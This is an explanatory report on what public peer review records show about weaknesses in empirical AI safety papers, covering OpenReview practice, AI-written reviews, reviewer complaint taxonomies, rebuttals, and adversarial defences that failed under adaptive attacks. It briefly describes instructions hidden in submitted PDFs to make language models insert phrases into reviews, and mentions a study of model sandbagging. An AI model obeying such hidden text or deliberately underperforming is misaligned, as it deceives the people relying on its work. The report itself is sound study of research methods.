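# What public peer review records reveal about recurring weaknesses in empirical AI safety papers

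## What public peer review records contain and leave out

Peer review is the assessment of a research paper by other specialists before a journal or conference publishes it. In most sciences these assessments stay private, but several of the main machine learning venues post them online, so anyone can read what reviewers thought was wrong with a paper. A paper's public review record consists of the reviews, scores, author replies and decision that the venue posts.

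These records bear on AI safety because the field relies on empirical papers. Researchers test whether a defence stops attacks on a model, whether a method for explaining a model's behaviour is accurate, or whether a benchmark measures the property it is named after. In this report, "safety paper" means a paper on the safety, interpretability or evaluation of AI systems. Some claims in these papers have not held up, and readers can check the public record for signs that reviewers anticipated the problems. A flagged flaw is a methodological weakness that at least one reviewer wrote down before the decision. An unflagged flaw is a weakness that came to light after publication and that no public review of the paper mentions.

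No published study appears to have coded the reviews of safety papers and then followed those papers to see which claims failed, so the evidence has to come from general studies of peer review and from individual papers whose reviews are public and whose claims were later checked. What either source can show depends on what the review records contain.

### From submission to decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes more of its reviewing public than the other large conferences do. Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, a website that ICLR and many other venues use for reviewing. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers assign several reviewers to each submission. Under ICLR's author guidelines for the 2027 conference, papers were due on September 16, 2026 and reviews on October 29. Authors then had two weeks to post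 a public reply, called a rebuttal, and upload revised versions. From November 12 to December 2, the reviewers conferred in private with the area chair, who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, usually in a written meta-review. Authors learn the outcome on December 9. Reviewers may rewrite their reviews and change their scores after reading the rebuttal, and ICLR instructs them in its reviewer guide to explain what did or did not change their minds.

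In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. The organisers accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%.

Review forms differ in detail, but the one used in 2026 by ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is typical. Reviewers first summarise the paper in terms its authors would accept, then describe its strengths and weaknesses in free text. They score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also list questions whose answers could change their minds, and give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The soundness score is the most relevant to a paper's flaws because it covers whether the evidence supports the central claims, and ICML instructs reviewers to judge it separately from impact.

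Reviewers who give a confidence score of 5 attest that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details. No lower score includes that claim, and a 3, "fairly confident", means that such details "were not carefully checked". ICLR also doesn't require reviewers to read appendices or look at a paper's code. So when a review doesn't mention a flaw, that is only weak evidence that anyone looked for it.

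Changes to the forms can also distort comparisons between years. In 2025 ICML asked reviewers separately whether clear and convincing evidence supported the claims, whether they had checked the proofs, and whether they had checked the experimental designs. The 2026 form combines these questions into one box for strengths and weaknesses. The number of reviews that discuss experimental design could therefore fall even if the papers and the reviewers' care stayed the same. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks a narrower question. Its reviewers answer yes or no, with an explanation, on whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims.

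### What each venue publishes

ICLR publishes the most peer review material. Its reviews are visible on OpenReview from the day they are released, weeks before any decision, and stay there whether the paper is accepted or rejected. A paper withdrawn after the submission deadline also stays on the site, along with any reviews, and ICLR reveals the authors' names immediately. For rejected papers, it reveals the names after the decision, a practice that the ICLR chairs date to the start of the conference's open reviewing. Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, counted more than 36,000 ICLR discussion threads from 2017 to 2025, covering both accepted and rejected papers.

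Like ICLR, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has public reviews from as far back as 2013, but its rule is more selective. The NeurIPS guidelines for 2025 and for its 2026 evaluations and datasets track both provide for publishing the reviews, meta-reviews and author discussion of accepted papers. For rejected papers, authors can choose whether to make these public. ICML adopted the same arrangement only in 2025, announcing it to authors as "new this year". TMLR has reviewed papers openly on OpenReview since it began in 2022.

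Few authors choose to make the reviews of their rejected papers public. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to the *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics. Reviews are public for the 3,260 accepted papers and for 162 rejected ones, fewer than 2% of the papers that were not accepted. For the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer venue, Paper Copilot's *COLM 2025 Venue Overview* has ratings for 418 papers, all accepted.

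The missing rejections matter a good deal for any study of flaws, because peer review is supposed to reject flawed papers. Suppose that 40 of the papers sent to a venue have a weak baseline (the simpler or older method against which authors compare a new one). Reviewers flag 30 of them, or three quarters. The venue rejects 25 of those 30 and accepts the other five, along with the ten unflagged papers. An archive of accepted papers then contains only 15 of the flawed papers, five of them with the flaw on record, so reviewers seem to have noticed only a third. The archive also overrepresents flaws that reviewers and area chairs considered tolerable, because papers with flaws they considered fatal were rejected. Letting authors opt in does not fix this, because those who agree to publish their rejections are unlikely to be typical.

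For these reasons, the large studies of what reviewers write tend to use ICLR. Its archive is also useful for studying papers from other venues, because authors often submit a rejected paper elsewhere, revised or not, while ICLR's site keeps the old version and its reviews. A paper that NeurIPS accepted with mild comments may have harsher reviews at ICLR under an earlier title, and a fair search for flaws that reviewers flagged has to include those reviews.

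### Replication, refutation and retraction

Even when a paper's reviews are public, its "failure" still needs a definition, because the word can refer to three different outcomes.

A replication is an attempt, successful or not, to obtain a paper's result again, using the original code or an independent implementation. TMLR encourages replications with a Reproducibility Certification. One went to a study re-examining SLICE, a method for explaining the outputs of image classifiers (TMLR, 2025). A refutation is later work showing that a paper's main claim is false or unsupported, even if others can reproduce the paper's numbers. A retraction formally withdraws a published paper from the scientific record. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 retractions across all fields in 2023, but machine learning conferences mostly lack a formal procedure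 for correcting published papers.

A paper can replicate and still be wrong. Lee also cites a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on weak baselines. In a hypothetical paper of this kind, a neural network solves an equation ten times faster than a conventional solver. A second team reruns the code and gets the same speed-up, so the paper replicates. A third team compares the network with a well-tuned modern solver and finds no advantage. The paper's numbers were correct and it has not been retracted, but its claim that the network beats numerical methods is no longer supported.

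A study that tested reviews only against replication results could misjudge reviewers. If a paper's results replicated, the study would score the comment "the baseline is too weak" as a false alarm, even if the baseline was too weak.

### Edits, private discussion and unreviewed work

Public reviews are usually final versions. When a reviewer edits a review, the new text replaces the old, so readers can't distinguish a complaint the reviewer deleted after a good rebuttal from one nobody made. Editing is common. Nitya Thakkar of Stanford University presented a randomised trial at NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) in which some ICLR 2025 reviewers received private, AI-generated advice on making their comments clearer and more specific. Of these reviewers, 27% changed their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than among those who received no advice. ICML's 2026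 form partly remedies the problem with a final field where reviewers state whether the rebuttal answered their main concerns.

Much of the discussion about a paper is also private. ICLR's private discussion for 2027 ran for three weeks, longer than the public one, and authors and reviewers can send confidential comments to the area chair at other times. In 2026 ICLR encouraged area chairs to meet reviewers by video call about borderline papers. If a reviewer withdrew an objection on such a call, or another reviewer persuaded the area chair to discount it, readers might find out only from the meta-review.

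For AI safety, the largest gap in the public record is papers with no reviews at all. AI companies publish a good deal of influential research on their own websites, and independent researchers post theirs on forums. In May 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a widely read study on its own site about sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity down into separate, interpretable features. Critics complained, among other things, that the study did not compare its method of editing a model's behaviour with any baseline. Conference reviewers make the same kind of complaint, but these critics made theirs in forum threads after publication, where no area chair could hold the paper back until the complaint was answered.

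The distinction between flaws that reviewers flagged and flaws they missed does not apply to unreviewed papers, because no reviewer had the chance to catch them. Reviewed papers also may not be representative of the field. Company researchers may have colleagues who read drafts more closely than any conference reviewer would, or colleagues with a stake in the result, and no public record shows which.

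### The OpenReview leak of November 2025

ICLR's 2026 reviews are an exception to the pattern of final versions because of a data leak. On November 27, 2025, the organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than ten thousand ICLR papers, 45% of the conference according to ICLR, and the data were circulating online. One person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and there were reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. People may have known of the bug since November 11, when the reviews came out, so the organisers could not rule out improper pressure at any point in the discussion.

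The organisers froze the discussion and restored the text and score of every review to what they were before the rebuttals. They also moved each paper to a new area chair, who had to read the original reviews and any discussion that had taken place, and judge where that discussion would have ended. They later found that acceptance decisions had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the decisions as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular paper got the decision it would otherwise have had. ICML, which also depends on OpenReview, announced that it would double its donation to the platform to pay for security audits and a bug bounty, among other things.

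Because of the reset, the 2026 reviews preserve what reviewers objected to before authors could reply. Edits normally erase those objections. But the scores don't show which rebuttals persuaded reviewers, so a study of whether rebuttals resolve flagged flaws would have to exclude that year or work from the comments in the threads.

### Reviews written by AI

AI may also have written some of the same year's reviews. In November 2025 Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran the company's EditLens detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews. EditLens sorts text into five grades from fully human to fully AI-generated. It graded 15,899 reviews, about 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). As a check, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it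 graded none of them as fully AI-generated.

An independent test supports part of this. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and used large language models (LLMs) to polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, though the human reviews may have been in its training data. It also labelled as "AI" 3.1% of the reviews that an LLM had polished only for grammar and flow, which ICLR allows.

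That error rate is too low to explain the headline figure. Even if all 76,139 reviews had been written by humans and lightly polished, a 3.1% error rate would account for only about 2,400 of the 15,899 flagged. Reviews of mixed origin are a more serious problem. Saha and colleagues warn that when a reviewer notes the main points and a model expands them into prose, detectors can label the review as fully AI-generated, although the judgement is human. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a model produced most of the wording, but a poor estimate of how often it also supplied the opinion. Emi suspects that it often did, because scores rise with the degree of AI involvement, but reviewers who use a model to write their reviews may already be more lenient or less attentive.

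Figures from other venues measure different things and do not form a trend. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) measured text rather than whole reviews, and estimated that LLMs had substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. At ICML 2026, the organisers hid instructions in each submitted PDF, legible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that this caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. It put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. The 1% is a minimum for LLM use, because the organisers acted only against reviewers bound by the ban, and the method mainly caught those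 who pasted a model's output unchanged. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and everything else written by 51 repeat offenders, so these reviews are missing from the 2026 ICML record.

ICLR was more lenient. It ran two detectors on all its 2026 reviews, told area chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely AI-generated, and left the chairs to judge their quality. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to also submit their own assessment, written without one. Senior organisers may read these assessments, but authors will not see them.

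AI-written reviews also make counts of flagged flaws harder to interpret. Emi observed that complaints in these reviews are typically requests for a larger test set, more examples, or more ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), even where the paper already has very similar ones. Human reviewers ask for the same things, sometimes with good reason. For the 2026 reviews, a reader has to check the paper itself to tell whether a complaint about a missing ablation identifies a real weakness or is a stock phrase.

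## What reviewers criticise most and what changes before publication

ICLR's open archive lets researchers count reviewers' objections across a whole conference. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected 74,776 reviews of 19,077 papers submitted to the 2024 and 2025 conferences. They saved the scores when ICLR first released the reviews and again after the rebuttals, so they could track changes that OpenReview no longer displays.

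### Ten categories of weakness

The researchers classified complaints about a sample of 4,000 papers. They started from categories in an earlier study of a computational linguistics conference, read the reviews of 20 papers, and added categories where the old ones did not fit. They found nothing new in another ten papers, so they settled on ten categories and 51 subcategories. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the weaknesses in the sampled reviews.

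| Category | Complaints it covers |
|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | Lack of originality, incremental improvement, no clear contribution, overclaimed novelty, overlap with earlier work, immature work |
| Motivation | Weak motivation, unimportant problem, no clear relevance |
| Methodology and technical soundness | Weak theoretical justification, unrealistic assumptions, needless complexity, cherry-picked design choices, unclear algorithm, impractical computing needs, neglect of established techniques |
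| Experiments and evaluation | Weak baselines, too few datasets, small-scale tests, poor generalisation, no error analysis, missing ablations, no significance tests, no human evaluation, unjustified metrics, unfair comparisons, poor reproducibility |
| Results | Marginal gains, overinterpretation, unexplained findings, weak explanation, no worked examples |
| Data | Unavailable dataset, poor quality, missing documentation, no measure of agreement between annotators, toy data only |
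| Writing and presentation | Unclear problem definition, poor structure, jargon, weak figures, inconsistent terms, bad grammar, contribution not clearly communicated |
| Broader impact and ethics | No discussion of risks, unrealistic claims of impact, neglect of bias, fairness or safety |
| Related work | Missing related work, missing important earlier work, outdated references |
| Fit for the venue | Mismatch with the venue |

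Reviewers who criticised experiments most often cited weak or insufficient baselines, too few datasets or too narrow a domain, missing ablations, and poor reproducibility, such as missing code or details. Those who criticised novelty mostly said that a paper overlapped with earlier work, lacked originality or made no clear contribution. Reviewers criticised low-rated papers for unclear writing and poorly described algorithms as well as weak experiments.

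Many of these complaints concern something missing from the paper. A reviewer who knows the field can spot a missing baseline or ablation by reading the paper, but usually has to look at the code to find a bug. None of the 51 subcategories is for coding errors or miscalculated results.

The labelling method also hides unusual complaints. The researchers told GPT-4o to avoid the label "Other" and to use a listed category even if the connection was "as little as 1%", so it would probably have put a rare complaint specific to one subfield under a standard category. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels 84% of the time, but the researchers measured this on the same ten papers they had used to choose the best prompt, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

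### Which complaints go with low ratings

Kargaran and colleagues examined which complaints matter most by fitting a statistical model that predicts a review's rating from its length and the kinds of strength and weakness it mentions. They grouped ratings into four bands and put all the inputs on a common scale, so a larger coefficient means that an input has more influence on the predicted rating. Complaints about novelty had an average coefficient of 0.47, and complaints about experiments had one of 0.32. The coefficients were smaller for complaints about methodology (0.23) and motivation (0.20), and for every kind of praise.

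The gap between novelty and experiments is sizeable, but the model is crude. It scored 0.49 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, and a version that used only word counts scored 0.43. The result is also a correlation, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper for other reasons may write that it is not novel because that complaint is easy to make and hard to rebut.

Reviewers' overall ratings correlated more strongly with their scores for a paper's contribution than with their scores for its soundness. A high rating therefore partly reflects a judgement that the idea is new, which has little bearing on whether later researchers will refute the paper's claims.

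Reviewers also criticise accepted papers at length. They wrote an average of 206 words on the weaknesses of each rejected paper, 175 on each paper accepted as a poster (the ordinary form of acceptance), and 168 on each paper chosen for a talk (the most selective category). Most accepted papers therefore probably have some flaws flagged in their reviews, so knowing that a paper has them is of little help in predicting which claims will fail.

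### Two later taxonomies

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) derived their categories of complaint from the reviews themselves. They converted each weakness that human reviewers and three language models had listed for 300 ICLR 2026 papers into numbers representing its meaning, then had an algorithm group similar statements. They settled on 14 groups, read the contents of each, and named it.

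Most of the 14 groups match something in Kargaran and colleagues' list: weak baselines, narrow or small-scale experiments, missing ablations, poor statistics, weak theory, unclear writing, high computing requirements and limited novelty. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the categories reflect what reviewers write, because the grouping algorithm was not given a list of categories. The exact number of groups is less meaningful, since the data did not clearly support 14 over other numbers.

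A few groups of criticisms are specific to one subject, so a general list would not show them. One covers reward design in reinforcement learning, and another covers incomplete security testing, including not testing defences against realistic attacks or adaptive ones, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Under Kargaran and colleagues' scheme, GPT-4o would have had to classify that second criticism as something like weak baselines or unrealistic assumptions.

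The study also found more complaints about missing baseline comparisons, and fewer about computing costs, from the language models than from humans. By 2024, language models had written or heavily edited some conference reviews, so they may account for some of the baseline complaints in Kargaran and colleagues' sample.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, drew on more venues: ICLR, NeurIPS and the language-processing conference EMNLP. To train a model to suggest specific revisions, they collected about 40,000 criticisms of 15,819 papers and matched each to the part of the rebuttal that answered it. A language model helped propose the categories, and people refined them into two levels. Kargaran and colleagues' list also has two levels, but two of the researchers drew it up by reading reviews themselves. One *ACTREVIEW* label, "missing or insufficient theoretical justification",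 is almost identical to one of Kargaran and colleagues' labels and also corresponds to a group in the 300-paper study.

The way Ma and colleagues collected criticisms favours those that authors chose to answer. Objections that authors ignored, perhaps because they had no good reply, are less likely to appear, but may matter most for whether a claim later fails.

### Sorting the reviews of safety papers

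An early AI alignment paper shows how this kind of coding works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents using human preferences instead of a score to maximise. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one they preferred, and the system learned a goal from those choices. The agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions.

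On the review page published by NIPS (2017), as NeurIPS was then called, Reviewer 1's opening assessment criticises the paper only for offering "little theory and no guarantees". This belongs under methodology, as weak theoretical justification, but it could count as one criticism or two, which makes complaints hard to tally.

The praise in the same passage is more varied. The reviewer called the problem important (motivation), the approach interesting (novelty) and the experiments well conducted (experiments and evaluation). They also noted that the method was competitive with learning from the true reward (results), and recommended acceptance. So at least this reviewer criticised the lack of theory but was content for the paper to be accepted without it.

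The lack of a theory also could not refute the paper's main claim. The abstract reports that the method works in experiments, which can be true whether or not anyone can explain why. *CLAIMCHECK*, a dataset by Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), helps show how often criticisms target a specific claim. Its annotators read 60 reviews of 41 rejected NeurIPS papers and picked out 168 criticisms that seemed to dispute something the paper asserted. They could link only 120 of these to a particular claim.

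None of these studies counts complaints separately by subject area, so they cannot show directly whether safety papers attract a different mix of complaints from other papers. The closest evidence comes from *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026), a study of 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. To compare AI-written reviews with official ones, Jin used language models, with human checks, to split the official reviews into 670 separate concerns and record how the area chair judged each one.

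Jin describes examples from several anonymised papers but doesn't count the concerns by type. Eight of the examples fit Kargaran and colleagues' categories as follows.

| Reviewers' concern, as Jin paraphrases it | Category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A defence extends existing methods | Novelty: incremental improvement | Helped to sink the paper |
| The same paper compares it with too few other defences | Experiments: weak baselines | Helped to sink the paper |
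| The same paper tests it on only two model families | Experiments: poor generalisation | Helped to sink the paper |
| An attack paper mostly packages known ideas | Novelty: lack of originality | Accepted as a limitation |
| A benchmark covers only one operating system | Experiments: limited domain | Accepted as a limitation |
| It is unclear how that benchmark's simulation relates to real-world risk | Experiments: lack of real-world validation | Accepted as a limitation |
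| The estimator behind a paper's core metric lacks formal validation | Experiments: unjustified metrics | Resolved |
| An attack paper assumes that attackers can compromise large platforms such as the BBC | Methodology: unrealistic assumptions | Conference accepted the paper |

All eight fit the general categories, and the three complaints that sank the defence paper (novelty, baselines and narrow testing) are among the most common at ICLR as a whole. Their content, however, is specific to safety. Reviewers asked whether an attacker could do what a paper assumed, and whether a simulated danger corresponded to a real one. In a *CLAIMCHECK* example that appears to concern sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the reviewer wanted a significance test to rule out random variation. That is a standard statistical complaint, but without such a test the authors could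 not show that any sandbagging had occurred.

These examples suggest that reviewers make familiar kinds of complaint about safety papers, even when the subjects are unfamiliar. The evidence is thin, though, because Jin chose the examples to illustrate how AI reviewers behave, and they may not be typical. Jin also selected the 48 papers from about 2,950 because they had at least three substantive reviews, at least two specific technical concerns and a clearly explained decision. This excluded papers whose reviews were vague or whose area chair wrote little, which probably makes reviewing in the field look more careful than it is.

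### What happens to scores after a rebuttal

Most scores do not change after authors reply. Kargaran and colleagues found that 81% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Scores rose in 17% of cases in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and only about 1% fell in each year. The most common changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, so many of the changes were close to the borderline between rejection and acceptance.

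Because each paper has several reviewers, these small percentages affect many papers. In 2025 the average rating rose for about half of all papers. ICLR accepted 56% of those, compared with 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. The researchers also ranked papers by average score before and after the rebuttals, and nearly 20% of those initially in the top 30% dropped out of it. The conference accepts roughly 30% of submissions, so in 2025 nearly 700 papers changed places with others around the cut-off. Area chairs don't simply follow the ranking, so the number of decisions that changed could be higher or lower.

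An unchanged score does not necessarily mean that a reviewer considered the authors' reply and rejected it. Of the 2025 reviews with unchanged scores, 61% came from reviewers who posted nothing in the discussion with the authors. About a third had no contribution from the authors either. The record usually does not show whether a silent reviewer read a reply and stood by the score or never looked at it.

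A raised rating is also weak evidence that the authors fixed anything, because it can rise when they clear up a misunderstanding or the reviewer becomes more enthusiastic, even if the experiments stay the same. Reviewers raised 10,728 ratings in 2025, but they also changed the soundness score, which covers the evidence for the claims, in only 12% of those cases. Soundness has only four levels, so a modest improvement might not change it.

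Reviewers also seem to influence one another. Of the factors that Kargaran and colleagues tested, a reviewer's initial rating and the other reviewers' average rating best predicted a change in that reviewer's rating. Reviewers who initially gave lower ratings than the others tended to raise them. Many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, before most authors could have replied. The analysis cannot separate this influence from other causes, because all reviewers could see one another's reviews.

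The content of the rebuttal was less strongly associated with score changes. Scores tended to rise after replies that offered evidence, such as new experiments or a pointer to results already in the paper, and to stay the same after vague defences. But the estimates for these strategies varied a good deal when the researchers repeated the analysis, and scores also tended to rise after replies that agreed or disagreed with the reviewer without giving a reason.

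### Fixed, argued away or left in the paper

Scores apply to whole reviews, so they can't show what happened to an individual criticism. Jin's study follows each of the 670 concerns to the area chair's decision and gives it one of seven labels. A concern was decisive if it was one of the area chair's reasons for rejecting the paper, and resolved if the authors had dealt with it. The other five labels cover concerns that the area chair accepted as a limitation, dismissed, recast as a feature of the work, left unresolved, or didn't mention.

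Seventy-nine concerns were decisive, meaning they gave the area chair a reason for rejection. That is an average of just over three for each of the 24 rejected papers. Another 170 concerns were resolved. The remaining 421, or 63% of the total, were neither decisive nor resolved.

Authors can fix a flaw by running the missing experiment or correcting the text. Jin counted a concern as resolved only if a reviewer or area chair confirmed it was resolved or the paper showed a visible fix, so an author's promise was not enough. Of the 170 resolved concerns, 40 had no corresponding fix in the version of the paper Jin examined.

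Jin examined the final version of accepted papers but usually the original submission of rejected ones, which could not have contained a later fix. The 40 cases probably include many of these rejected papers, so they do not show that a quarter of authors failed to keep their promises. However, Jin does describe an accepted paper whose final version lacked a fix for a concern marked as resolved. The published paper is therefore a better guide than the discussion to whether the authors corrected a flaw.

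Authors can also respond to a criticism by arguing that the reviewer misread the paper or that the requested test would not bear on the claim. If the area chair agrees, the criticism no longer affects the decision and the paper need not change. That is the right outcome if the reviewer was wrong, but a persuasive rebuttal can also leave a real flaw in the paper, and the objection will look settled to anyone who later reads the record.

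A venue may also accept a paper despite a flaw that everyone recognises. Jin rated the attack paper's limited novelty as a major weakness, but the area chair treated it as an acceptable limitation. Reviewers of a benchmark paper objected that the language model used to judge safety agreed poorly with human judges. This affects whether the benchmark's scores can be trusted, but the conference still selected the paper for a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance.

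The type of complaint evidently does not determine whether a paper is rejected. Limited novelty and a narrow range of tests each contributed to the rejection of one safety paper but were tolerable in another. Jin also lists two complaints about whether an evaluation captures the full effect of an attack. In a rejected paper, this was a major, decisive flaw because the success measure did not show that the attack had achieved any real harm. In an accepted paper, reviewers worried that scoring individual steps might miss the overall effect, and Jin classed the problem as moderate and resolved.

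These differences may reflect how much each paper depended on the weak point. They may also partly reflect Jin's definition of the labels, under which no concern about an accepted paper could count as decisive. If an area chair overlooked or underestimated a serious flaw in an accepted paper, that flaw would be labelled non-decisive. The labels measure a concern's influence on the decision, which may differ from its scientific importance.

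The ICLR leak adds another complication, because 26 of the 48 papers came from the 2026 conference. When a concern about one of those papers counts as resolved, that often reflects a new area chair's reading of an interrupted discussion.

Decisive reasons for rejection can be unrelated to the science. For the rejected defence paper, Jin found four decisive concerns: novelty, baselines, the narrow choice of models, and the reviewers' failure to take part in the discussion. The authors could do nothing about the last one, and it had no bearing on whether their defence worked.

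### Criticisms that are factually wrong

Some of the flaws reviewers report are not real. In *ReviewScore* (2025), Ryu, Jang and colleagues estimated how often reviewers get their facts wrong. They recruited 15 graduate students in AI, split them into five groups by research interest, and had each group check the reviews of eight ICLR papers from 2021 to 2023. The students assessed 514 criticisms and 143 questions. A criticism counted as misinformed if it was incorrect or rested on a false premise about the paper, and a question counted as misinformed if the paper already answered it.

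By this test, 15.2% of the criticisms (about 78 of the 514) and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. Many criticisms rest on several premises, some of them unstated. For example, a reviewer who calls a method impractical because it needs a large labelled dataset assumes both that the method needs one and that such data are hard to get. If the paper shows that the method works without labels, the criticism fails.

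The estimate depends on difficult judgements. Three students scored each point independently on a five-point scale, reconsidered the scores on which they differed widely, and discussed the cases that remained. Before the final discussion, the typical group had moderate agreement, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the points counted as misinformed are probably open to dispute.

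Two features of the study could have raised the error rate. The students could read the replies, in which authors naturally argue that the reviewer was mistaken, and they chose the papers themselves. If they tended to choose papers that later succeeded, they would have found more criticisms that looked wrong in hindsight. The reviews predate the wide use of ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether AI-written reviews contain more such errors.

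Ryu and colleagues' figure also covers only factual errors about a paper, not criticisms that are accurate but unimportant, such as a request for a tenth dataset when nine already support the claim. It is harder to judge whether a criticism is both accurate and important. In a trial for Ou and colleagues' *CLAIMCHECK*, five annotators, all doctoral students or full-time researchers, rated how far they agreed with criticisms from five reviews. Their ratings matched only slightly better than chance, with agreement below 0.2 on the same kind of scale.

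Language models cannot yet do this checking reliably. Ryu and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to identify the misinformed points. The models' answers agreed only moderately with the students' judgements, and in most disagreements the model had either reasoned badly or agreed with a minority of the students. The models were better at recognising questions that the paper had already answered than at judging assertions made without supporting reasons. Newer models may do better, but the low agreement among human experts would still make it hard to tell which of the models' answers were right.

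## Robustness claims tested against weak attacks

Later tests can show whether a reviewer was right to doubt a claim. Researchers have run many such tests on defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The input is usually a picture, and the attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A model that had correctly labelled the picture "cat" might then label it "truck".

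Suppose a classifier assigns the correct label y to an image x. An adversarial example is a second image x′ that differs from x by no more than a fixed limit, ε, but that the classifier labels as something other than y. Researchers often measure the difference as the largest change to any one pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

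A defence changes the model, its training or its input to prevent such errors. Its authors usually claim a certain accuracy under attack, for example that the model still labels 57% of test images correctly when an attacker with full access to it can change each pixel by up to 0.031. This claim covers every possible attack within that limit, but the authors can only measure accuracy under the attacks they run. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and a weak attack produces a high figure whether or not the defence works.

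A test is weak if the attacker ignores the defence. Suppose a defence blurs each image before passing it to the classifier. An attacker who doesn't know this will look for changes that fool the classifier alone, and the blurring may remove them. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the finished defence in mind, and so looks for changes that survive blurring. Real attackers can do the same, so a defence tested only against attackers who ignore it has not passed a meaningful test.

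### Gradient masking

Standard attacks rely on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. The most common one, projected gradient descent, repeats a simple step:

x_new = trim(x_old + α × sign(gradient))

The attack moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and recalculates the gradient. It may repeat these steps hundreds of times.

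Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows but leaves the model vulnerable. For example, a defence might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the researchers record high accuracy. But a slightly larger change would move the pixel to the next tenth, and an attacker who finds such changes by another method can still fool the model.

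*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways the design of a defence can mask gradients. Rounding and numerical errors can make the gradient wrong or remove it. Randomness can make it differ each time the model runs. Very long chains of computation can make it shrink almost to zero or grow too large to use.

They also listed signs of masking that readers can look for in a paper's results. A single-step attack should not do better than a many-step one, and an attacker who can't see inside the model should not do better than one who can. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Attacks should succeed more often as the budget grows, and with an unlimited budget they should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If any of these fails to hold, the attack is probably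 at fault, and the reported accuracy is too high.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They excluded two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed security only against attackers without access to the model. Nine papers remained, one of which proposed a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a full defence. The team attacked each one using the budget and attacker's knowledge that its authors had assumed.

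Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely, with accuracy under attack falling to 0% for four of them, 5% for the fifth and 9% for the sixth. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with a similar one from an image-generating network. It failed partially, keeping 55% accuracy, but this was on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs.

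The two defences that survived used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. A version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an attack budget of 0.031. A variant by Na and colleagues kept about 15% with half that budget. These defences survived in the sense that the team could not refute the papers' claims, and Na and colleagues had claimed little. Madry and colleagues had already checked their results for all the signs of masking on the list.

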